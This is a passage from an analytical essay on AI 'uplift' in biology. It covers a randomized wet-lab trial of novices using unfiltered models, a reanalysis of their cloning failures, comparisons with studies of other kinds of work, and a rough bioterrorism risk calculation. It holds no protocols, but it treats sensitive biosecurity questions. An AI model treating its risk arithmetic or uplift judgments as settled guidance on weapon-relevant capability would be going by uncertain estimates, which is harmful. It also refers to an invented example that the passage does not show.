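In another test in the same system card, Anthropic had Claude answer 33 questions about biological weapons and compared it with people who had doctorates in the field. Anthropic treated the model working alone as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold. But in Scale AI's study, novices using a model often did much worse than the model alone, so a company that tests only the model could overestimate how much it would help a beginner.

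## What happens in the laboratory

Novices with a chatbot can match experts on some written tests, but those tests leave out the physical work that sceptics consider the hardest part of biology. In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to test whether they could use AI for laboratory tasks that, in METR's words, "they could not otherwise perform". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

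### How the trial worked

Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The organisers blocked all AI tools for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 said in exit surveys that they had occasionally used AI anyway.

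The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, and the main question was how many people would complete all three.

The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try as often as they liked. Participants went by made-up names such as "Wise Wolf", and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over, to keep the graders from guessing who had AI.

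Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates. About half came from biological fields and a third from other sciences or engineering. Their average score on a 30-point survey of laboratory experience was below five. They were novices at laboratory work, but many had probably attended biology lectures, so a randomly chosen adult might do worse.

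### The main result

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. The table gives the success rates for each task from Active Site's summary, with the differences from the full report.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | +4.2 points |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 points |
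| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 points |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 points |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059, meaning that chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it, and that difference is significant (P = 0.025).

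That isn't very strong evidence. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would roughly double both P values. They also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, at least one of four such tests would still come out significant nearly one time in five.

Speed points the same way, though. The group with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts instead of four. (The six days overstate how much faster the successful people were, because the calculation treats anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole eight weeks. Some of the difference just reflects the larger number of successes.)

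Cell culture requires sterile technique and an eye for whether cells are healthy, which is Ouagrham-Gormley's own example of tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the novices in the internet group, who had no AI, managed it alone within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues write that this was much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when they calculated the trial's size. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, so videos can evidently teach some of what written protocols leave out.

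A few novices matched trained staff at producing virus, with or without AI, though this is a rough comparison on one narrow measure. After the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, the researchers lowered the standard for success to what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of material available. Fourteen novices with AI and nine without it met that standard.

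Cell culture is the most informative task for comparing novices with experts. A trained cell biologist would pass it nearly every time without help, leaving room for a gain far smaller than 13.6 percentage points. If the novices' gain is real, they gained more than experts could have, but we can infer little from this about harder tasks on which experts often fail.

Success at these tasks also does not mean that someone could run a whole project. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises instead of using the product of one in the next.

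### How large a gain the trial could have missed

When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. A panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. About 6% of all participants completed them.

With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have seriously hindered participants or helped them enough to raise biosecurity concerns.

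The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which treats AI's effects on the different tasks as related but not identical and allows for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed without AI, the central estimate implies that about 14 would succeed with it.

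Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that the planned one had too few successes, and it generalises from only five tasks, so the range may be too narrow. But the range makes a very large effect unlikely. In Scale AI's study, a similar generation of models more than tripled novices' overall accuracy on written biology questions, a ratio outside the laboratory range. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company can't assume that a gain measured on written questions will carry over to the laboratory.

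### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

AI probably did help, but the evidence is much weaker than 21 out of 22 would suggest, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes the last step of a task has also completed all the earlier ones, so a few able people can put a group ahead on every step of that task. A better analysis, based on how far each person got, gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

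Much of the help seems to have come at the beginning. More of the AI group than the internet group started each task. In cloning, the AI group also first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may finish if they have more time. Some would, but others may just get stuck at the same step sooner. In cloning, the AI group led at every step except the last. A trained scientist seldom needs help starting a routine procedure, so this kind of help probably benefits mostly novices. For experts to benefit, AI would need to help them with the later steps.

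### Whether experience changed the gain

The trial directly tested whether people with more biology experience gained more or less from AI, which few studies in this field do. It found no significant difference (P = 0.27).

The estimate weakly suggests that AI helped less experienced participants more. For roughly every five additional points on the 30-point experience survey, the odds ratio for AI's benefit was about a third lower. But the 95% confidence interval runs from two-thirds lower to more than a third higher, so AI could have helped either the less experienced or the more experienced participants more.

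The test also covers a very narrow range of experience. About 84% of participants scored between 0 and 10 on the survey, and the two-week limit excluded anyone with much practice. We can't infer from differences among these beginners how AI would affect someone with ten years of laboratory experience.

Hong and colleagues ran the test only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. This makes it even less useful for judging whether AI complements expertise, since the models' step-by-step instructions worked well for cell culture. If experts gain more because they catch errors, their advantage should appear in tasks where models often make errors, as they did in cloning.

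In the same kind of test, people who had used language models more before the trial did not gain more from them. The estimate leans toward a larger gain for those who had used them less (P = 0.12). Within the AI group, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful, and neither were those who uploaded more images, although 40% of the group never uploaded any. These results don't support the idea that novices only need more practice with chatbots, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

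Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict who would succeed at cell culture. The odds ratios were almost the same in the internet and AI groups, at 1.95 and 1.84, and the direct test of the difference gave a P value of 0.90. The link was significant only in the internet group, but concluding from this that AI makes reasoning ability matter less would be the mistake described earlier, of treating one significant result and one non-significant result as a difference between groups.

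### The researchers' hypothesis about experts

Hong and colleagues think experts make better use of AI because they ask better questions and catch more errors. They suggest this could explain why AI helped so little in their trial, while other researchers have reported successful collaborations between AI systems and trained scientists.

The trial could not test this hypothesis because it included no experts. As support, the researchers point out that the AI group thought less of the models' help at the end of the trial than in the second week, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

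A simpler explanation for the AI group's disappointment is that the models gave bad advice and the novices eventually noticed. An expert might spot a bad suggestion in a minute, while a beginner finds out when the experiment fails several days later. The expert's advantage would shrink as the advice improved. If the problem was instead that novices couldn't ask good questions or carry out good answers, better models might not help them as much.

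### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to try to tell these explanations apart. They concentrated on cloning, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. Those choices require only a computer, so a language model should have been especially useful.

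Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the trial's original records listed 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so it looked as though the other 44 had a sound plan but lacked the skill to carry it out.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had used a method that could not work. That left 29 people with a workable plan.

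| People with AI who requested cloning materials | Original records | After the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Workable plan, but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

On the original count, poor bench work could account for 44 of the 48 failures. After the reanalysis, it could account for at most 17, and about two-thirds of the failures came from a bad plan. Most of the mistakes that had seemed to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge were made before the bench work began.

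The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials for this task. Incorrect advice therefore seems to explain much of the bad planning, though some participants may have misunderstood a good answer or never asked the model. A similar count of bad plans in the internet group would show whether the models made plans worse or were just no better than a search engine.

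The 41% figure is also uncertain because it is based on 29 people, which gives a margin of error from about 26% to 59%. Those 29 may also have been more able than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that we can't know how the people with bad plans would have done with good ones, and they say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%.

Using each person's last attempt may raise the figure further. Someone might start with the right plan, ruin it with poor technique, decide that the plan was wrong and switch to a worse one. The notebook would show a bad plan, although the original problem was technique. The opposite can also happen, when someone finds the right plan only in the last few days and runs out of time. It would help to know how many people changed their plans after a failure.

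We can still put rough limits on what good advice would have achieved. If all 31 people with bad plans had received good ones and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 13 more people would have finished, doubling the AI group's success rate in cloning from 16% to 32%. The internet group's rate was 18%. If none of the 31 could have managed the bench work, good advice would have made no difference. The true effect probably lies between these limits.

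Better cloning advice could also have changed the trial's main result. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who produced one needed only cloning to complete the core tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 4 of them also succeeded at cloning. In the internet group, 9 produced it and 5 of them succeeded at cloning. These numbers are small, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But with better cloning advice, up to 14 people in the AI group might have completed the core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group.

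### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models cope better with poor prompts and no longer make several of the mistakes that held these participants back. Hong and colleagues also mention newer systems designed for biology, which make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

If so, experts have lost some of the advantage they would have had in 2025. A skilled molecular biologist could have seen that the models were suggesting the wrong pieces of DNA, or could have phrased the question to avoid the error. Better answers should help novices most in steps like choosing DNA, which are hard only because they require knowledge, and where the user just has to follow the answer.

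No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, however, so there is better evidence that the advice has improved than that results have. Correct advice on cloning would not have helped the 17 people who failed despite good plans. Correct advice on virus production would not have helped much either if most of the failures there were due to technique, and the reanalysis of cloning doesn't show whether they were.

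SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with RAND, has taken a side in the argument about tacit knowledge. Nine days earlier it published the article by Jia and colleagues, and Nelly Mak co-wrote both. This is no reason to reject the counts, since they come from the participants' own notebooks, but deciding what someone used in a failed attempt can take judgment. A second team could settle any doubts by recoding the notebooks without seeing the first team's results.

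### Smaller studies with novices

Hong and colleagues say that earlier laboratory studies with novices are rare, and either very small or short. They cite Anthropic's eight-person pilot, work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and a 2025 study by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The Los Alamos study had ten participants, all laboratory employees without bench experience, who did a basic genetic engineering exercise with either an AI model or only the internet. The results tended to favour AI but weren't statistically significant, which was almost inevitable with ten people. If five had AI and all of them succeeded, the result would be significant only if at most one of the other five succeeded.

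In an early version of the study, the AI system instructed people to press a red button on a device that had no red button, which caused a lot of confusion. Someone who had used the device before would have ignored the instruction, but a beginner can't easily tell whether the advice is wrong or they are looking in the wrong place. A later setup with OpenAI's o1 made fewer mistakes of this kind, and a model that could see the device would be less likely to make them.

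AISI's work with novices doesn't settle the question either. Small or short studies like these can show where people get stuck, but they can't reliably measure how much AI helps.

### Skilled scientists in the laboratory

The most striking laboratory result for skilled users comes from OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), which reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can contribute something new to laboratory work, beyond explaining what is already in textbooks.

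But the number compares a new protocol with an old one. To measure how much GPT-5 helped the scientists, we would need similar scientists to try to improve the protocol without it, using the same amount of time and the same number of experiments. We don't know how much they would have improved it. Some standard protocols are far from the best possible because they already work well enough for most purposes, so anyone who tried might improve them a lot.

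A 79-fold gain in efficiency also doesn't mean that experiments succeed 79 times as often. A scientist who already gets enough product from the old protocol would notice little difference, while someone working with very scarce material might be able to do an experiment that was impossible before. The people who gain most might not be experts. We can't tell from OpenAI's headline figure whether the more efficient protocol tolerates clumsier technique, which would help beginners, or is harder to carry out, which would help people who are already skilled.

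Hong and colleagues mention several other successes with trained researchers, including a team of AI agents that designed small antibody-like proteins and CRISPR-GPT, which helps with gene-editing experiments. They contrast these successes with their own disappointing results, but the two kinds of evidence aren't comparable. Active Site registered its trial in advance and published the result even though AI did not help significantly. Researchers who demonstrate a new system usually choose a problem that suits it, and they are less likely to publish if it fails. Experts would therefore appear to benefit more even if the true gains were equal.

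There seems to be no controlled laboratory trial of AI with experts, or even with people who have some biological training. Active Site suggests extending its method to other skill levels, such as PhD students. Because most of them would get the top score in cell culture, such a trial would also have to record their time and attempts or add harder tasks.

Cloning would be a good first task to study because it includes a planning stage, where a trained person might catch a model's mistakes, and a bench stage, where a trained person has better manual skills. If researchers recorded each participant's plan before the bench work began, they could measure how much AI assistance helped at each stage.

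## What studies of other kinds of work can tell us

Until someone runs a trial like that, both sides have to rely on evidence from other kinds of work. People who expect AI to help the less skilled most usually cite studies of call centres, office writing and consulting. People who expect it to favour the skilled can cite studies of small businesses, where stronger owners gained and weaker ones lost, and of medical advice, where the public benefited very little from capable models. Many of these studies are larger than any in biology, and some followed people doing their real jobs. But very few participants were as inexperienced as a novice in a laboratory.

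### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and served small American businesses. From late 2020, the company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies during the chat and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore what it offered.

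With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more, while the best agents got only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The top agents gained so little on any measure that the choice of measure hardly affects the comparison.

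Managers decided who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's results before and after getting the assistant with those of agents still waiting for it. A small pilot in which the company chose the agents at random gave similar results.

Beginners probably gained most because of how the assistant was trained. Its makers used past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to those by top performers. The system could learn habits that good agents might struggle to describe, such as when to ask another question before offering a fix. Newer agents then began to write more like the best ones. The best agents had little to gain, because the system mostly suggested methods they already used. This is evidence that AI can spread tacit knowledge, at least when the work is done entirely in words.

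Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When a software fault cut off its suggestions, agents who had been using them still worked faster than before they had the assistant, especially if they had followed the suggestions closely.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which AI also disrupted the work of the top performers. AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems.

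### Writing and consulting

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang report a randomised experiment from early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and graders' scores rose by 18%.

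Writers who had scored badly on the first task gained one or two points in quality on a seven-point scale, while those who had scored well kept their high grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

Most people handed in what ChatGPT wrote. A third said they hadn't edited it at all, and the rest spent an average of just over three minutes editing after pasting it in. Longer editing did not lead to better grades, and people using ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw ChatGPT text that Noy and Zhang had graded for comparison.

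If everyone submits the model's work, they all get the same score. Suppose the model's draft would earn five points. A writer who would have earned three alone gains two points, one who would have earned five gains nothing, and one who would have earned six would score higher by submitting their own work. The weaker writers gain most because the model supplies the skill they lack.

This was possible because the tasks, as Noy and Zhang point out, fitted into short prompts and didn't require accurate facts or knowledge of a particular company. The two economists expected AI to complement skill more strongly in real jobs.

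The third study that people often cite for the democratization claim also gives reason to doubt it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and had the rest work without it. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that, on tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

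The less able consultants improved most. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a set of notes on the paper, gives improvements of 31% for the bottom half and 11% for the top half. Empirical Economics of AI, which summarises the 2023 version, gives 43% and 17%. In both cases the bottom half also gained more points, unless the top half started with scores at least two and a half times as high, which seems very unlikely within one selective firm.

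The researchers also set a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. It handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The introduction should have helped if these consultants mainly lacked skill with chatbots, but it may have made them trust the model more.

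MIT Sloan reports that even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks the model would handle well. Business Data Solutions notes that consultants with AI wrote more coherent answers when they were wrong, so a reader would have had trouble noticing the mistake. This case would support the complementarity claim only if the better consultants resisted the wrong answer more often. A fall of 14 to 25 points among people this capable suggests that many of them did not resist it.

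### Small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. They ran a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the others got written business guides.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that business owners who had been doing worse than most lost nearly 10% because of the assistant, while those who had been doing better "may have benefited by over 15%".

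Otis and colleagues had planned to compare the gains of stronger and weaker owners, and a direct test of the difference gave a P value of 0.013 in the 2024 version. They had also planned to look for differences by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and found neither. Correcting for all three tests raises the first P value only to about 0.04. Taken separately, the loss for weaker owners (P = 0.007) is more certain than the gain for stronger ones (P = 0.07).

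Better questions don't seem to be the reason. Weaker owners sent about 19 messages on average and stronger owners about 16. Both groups wrote about much the same topics and received similar advice. The researchers trained a program to classify owners as weaker or stronger from their messages, and it did no better than chance.

The difference arose when the owners chose among the two dozen or so suggestions each received. Weaker owners tended to choose generic ones. When they described recent changes to their business, about 51% of those with AI mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. Stronger owners more often found something that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts, or gaming accessories to rent out in a cybercafe.

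Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that weaker performers lacked the judgment to filter out bad advice. This is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of the text after the trial, and the weaker owners also had less money. Before the trial, some owners were making about $15 a month in profit and others more than $340. An owner with no cash might recognise the better suggestion and still cut her prices, because that costs nothing up front. In biology too, a well-equipped laboratory could act on advice that would be useless to someone with very few resources.

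### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 British adults in late 2024. Each read short descriptions of a patient's situation, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

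When Bean and colleagues gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and users added more later in only seven of those. Partly for this reason, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below their 94.9%. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in people's final answers, because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of those were right, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right one.

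The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition listed was relevant, which favored longer lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better than people with AI.

This is probably the best evidence from outside biology that a capable model can be of little use to an untrained person, but it doesn't show that a trained person would have done well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, even though the AI alone did better than they did. A meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, likewise found that people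 working with AI did worse on average than the AI alone. Highly trained people can therefore do worse than the AI they are using, as some novices do on biology tests.

### Experienced programmers

METR's trial of early 2025 became the standard example of AI slowing experts down. It involved 16 software developers with an average of five years' experience, according to Fortune. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers had expected it to save them time.

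Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with an AI coding tool built a simple web server twice as fast, and that the less skilled gained most. Peng and colleagues had chosen a small, standard task, whereas METR's developers were changing code they already knew well. An expert who knows what to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to read it, so the difference between the tasks may explain much of the difference in results.

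The slowdown doesn't seem to have lasted. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

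METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and METR lost some developers altogether for the same reason. One who stayed finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

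Neither trial included beginners, so neither can show whether experts gain less from AI than other people do. The first trial does show that skill doesn't guarantee a gain, but the second is a reason not to quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about experts today.

### A study of scientists that no longer counts

For a few months, the complementarity claim seemed to have strong support from a study of scientists, but MIT has since backed away from the paper. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted it in November 2024. It was about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. It also claimed that the best scientists gained most. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More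 Discoveries with AI* reports that the paper had impressed a winner of the Nobel Prize in economics.

MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. After a confidential review, it stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then. Privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, so outsiders can't check which parts of the data, if any, were sound.

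The paper is therefore not evidence for or against complementarity, because nobody trusts its data. It circulated widely before MIT's statement, so arguments from late 2024 or early 2025 that AI favours the best scientists may depend on it.

### Why the results differ

The less skilled gained most when the model could produce finished work better than their own, so that they had little to do except accept it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly found that customer-support agents who followed the model's suggestions more closely gained more.

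When the model is wrong, the result depends on whether anyone can see the mistake. A support agent who suggests a bad fix soon hears from the customer that it hasn't worked, and can try another. The agents' AI assistant also gave no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. The consultants had no such warnings. Their model's answer to the case it got wrong was fluent, and nobody told them about the error before they handed in their work. Beginners can recover from errors they can see, but catching hidden ones takes knowledge of the subject, and the consultants' results suggest that being clever and well educated isn't a good substitute for it.

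Judgment has more chances to affect results when work is longer and more open-ended. Otis and colleagues think this is why their results differ from those of earlier experiments, where the tasks were so narrow that the AI's advice was either mostly useful or mostly harmful. The Kenyan owners had months to use the assistant, could ask about any part of their business, and had to decide which few suggestions to follow.

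The owners also had to carry out the suggestions. A press release is finished once ChatGPT has written it, but an owner who decides to sell a new product has to find it, pay for it and persuade people to buy it. This has the same effect as *h* in the invented example, where the novice's better plans mostly failed at the bench.

The medical study doesn't fit this explanation well. The task was short, the models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the facts, and the participants only had to write down an answer, so they should have done about as well as the office workers. The difference seems to be that the office workers could put the whole task into a short prompt, while many people with medical questions left out symptoms that mattered. So it also matters whether the model gets a complete description of the problem or depends on the user to decide what is relevant.

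These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and each is based on only a few studies that differ in many other ways. No study has varied the length of the task or the visibility of errors within one group of workers to test whether this changes which skill group benefits more.

### The least skilled people in each study

When economists say that AI helps "low-skilled workers", they usually mean people who already do a job but are worse at it than their colleagues. The table gives a rough equivalent in biology for the least skilled group in each study.

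| Study | Least skilled people in it | Nearest equivalent in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Paid support agents who were new or had weak records | Mid-level actor, such as a new laboratory technician |
| Noy and Zhang | Experienced professionals who wrote a poor first piece | Mid-level actor |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | The lower half of consultants at a selective firm | Less able expert |
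| Otis and colleagues | Owners with below-average results | Mid-level actor with poor equipment |
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | Novice |
| METR | Experienced developers | Expert |

A support agent in her second month has passed a hiring process, knows the company's products to some extent and meets her manager every week. She understands the replies the AI assistant suggests, but an untrained person reading a laboratory protocol may not understand many of the terms.

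The studies in which AI narrowed the gap mostly compare mid-level people with top performers. They support the prediction that mid-level biologists will gain more than experts on work that a model does well, which OpenAI's outside testers also expected. They don't show that novices would gain even more. The only real novices in the table are members of the public, and AI had no effect on one measure of their performance and made the other worse.

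### Which biological work is similar

Written biology tests resemble the office-writing experiment. Each question is self-contained, so the user can paste it into a chatbot, and the answer is the finished product. We should therefore expect novices with AI to catch up with specialists on these tests. In Scale AI's study they largely did, although they still scored lower than the models alone.

A laboratory project has more in common with the Kenyan businesses and the medical cases. The user has to describe the problem, choose among several suggestions and carry one out, and may not notice a mistake for days. If the comparison holds, trained scientists should get more out of a model than novices, who might get little. The small and uncertain gains in Active Site's trial are consistent with this, but they could have other explanations, such as the models' bad advice on cloning.

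The support agents gained most on moderately rare problems, which they had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data for the assistant to handle. In biology, the equivalent might be a trained scientist borrowing a common technique from a neighbouring field. Several of Anthropic's testers reported something similar, saying that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. The comparison doesn't hold for procedures that few people have written about, because the support assistant gave no suggestions when it lacked data, whereas a general chatbot will often answer anyway.

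The support assistant also depended on records that biology mostly lacks. Its makers had complete transcripts of many conversations and knew whether each problem had been solved. A scientist's notebook captures far less of what she did. If companies that film scientists at work can collect similarly detailed data on a large scale and link it to results, the customer-support study will become a much better guide to laboratory work. Until then, it shows only that AI can spread tacit knowledge when written records contain traces of it.

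Most of these studies are also dated, because they used models between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. A current model might well solve the case that misled the consultants. More tasks would then resemble the office-writing experiment, with less need for a user who can catch mistakes. But a more knowledgeable model would have done little for the British participants, because their models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they were given the full facts. Those participants needed a model that asked about the missing symptoms, as a doctor would, and then made clear which of its suggestions to take seriously. A novice whose experiment has failed probably needs similar help from a model.

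A developer could try to measure how well its model helps beginners by having another model play the beginner. Bean and colleagues tried this with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated results also did not predict which cases the real people would find hard. A company that tested its model's help with biology on simulated novices could overestimate that help by just as much.

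## Turning gains into an estimate of risk

Even a perfect trial showing that experts gain more than novices would not tell us whose use of AI adds more risk. The risk a group adds depends on four things:

added risk = people in the group × share who intend harm × gain in chance of success × harm done by a success

The evidence so far measures how many percentage points AI assistance adds to people's chance of success. The group that gains the most can still add the least risk if it is very small or if almost nobody in it wants to hurt anyone.

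### Why numbers point to novices

Suppose one person in a million would try to kill a vast number of people if they could. Among 300 million Americans, there would be about 300 such people. Among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology, the expected number would be 0.2, which means there is an 82% chance that there are none.

If a success does the same harm whoever achieves it, experts add as much risk as novices only if an expert's gain is 1,500 times a novice's. Nobody's chance of success can rise by more than 100 percentage points. So if AI raises a novice's chance by more than a fifteenth of a percentage point, novices add more risk than experts, however much experts gain. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post, also attributes most of the risk to the many people and groups who would be motivated if the technology were widely available. It recommends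 making biological weapons harder for attackers with few resources to get.

But the figure of 1,500 depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Expert's gain needed for equal risk, as a multiple of a novice's |
|---|---|
| Equal intent and equal harm | 1,500 |
| Experts are ten times as likely to intend harm | 150 |
| An expert's success does ten times as much harm | 15 |
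| Only one novice in ten has the money and time to try | 1.5 |

In the first case of the invented example, the expert gained about 1.5 times as many points as the novice. The two groups would then add about the same risk under the assumptions in the last row, but novices would add about a thousand times as much as experts under those in the first row.

A tenfold difference in intent is plausible. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject. He reasons that biologists are more aware of the option, and that people are more likely to try something they expect to succeed at.

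On the other hand, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, and attacks are extremely rare. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few biologists intend harm, but it doesn't show that biologists are less likely than other people to intend it.

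### Why long projects point to experts

Suppose a project needs several tasks like the one in the invented example, done in a row, and failing any of them ends the project. As before, AI raises the novice's chance of passing each task from 4% to 12.6%, and the expert's from 63% to 75.6%.

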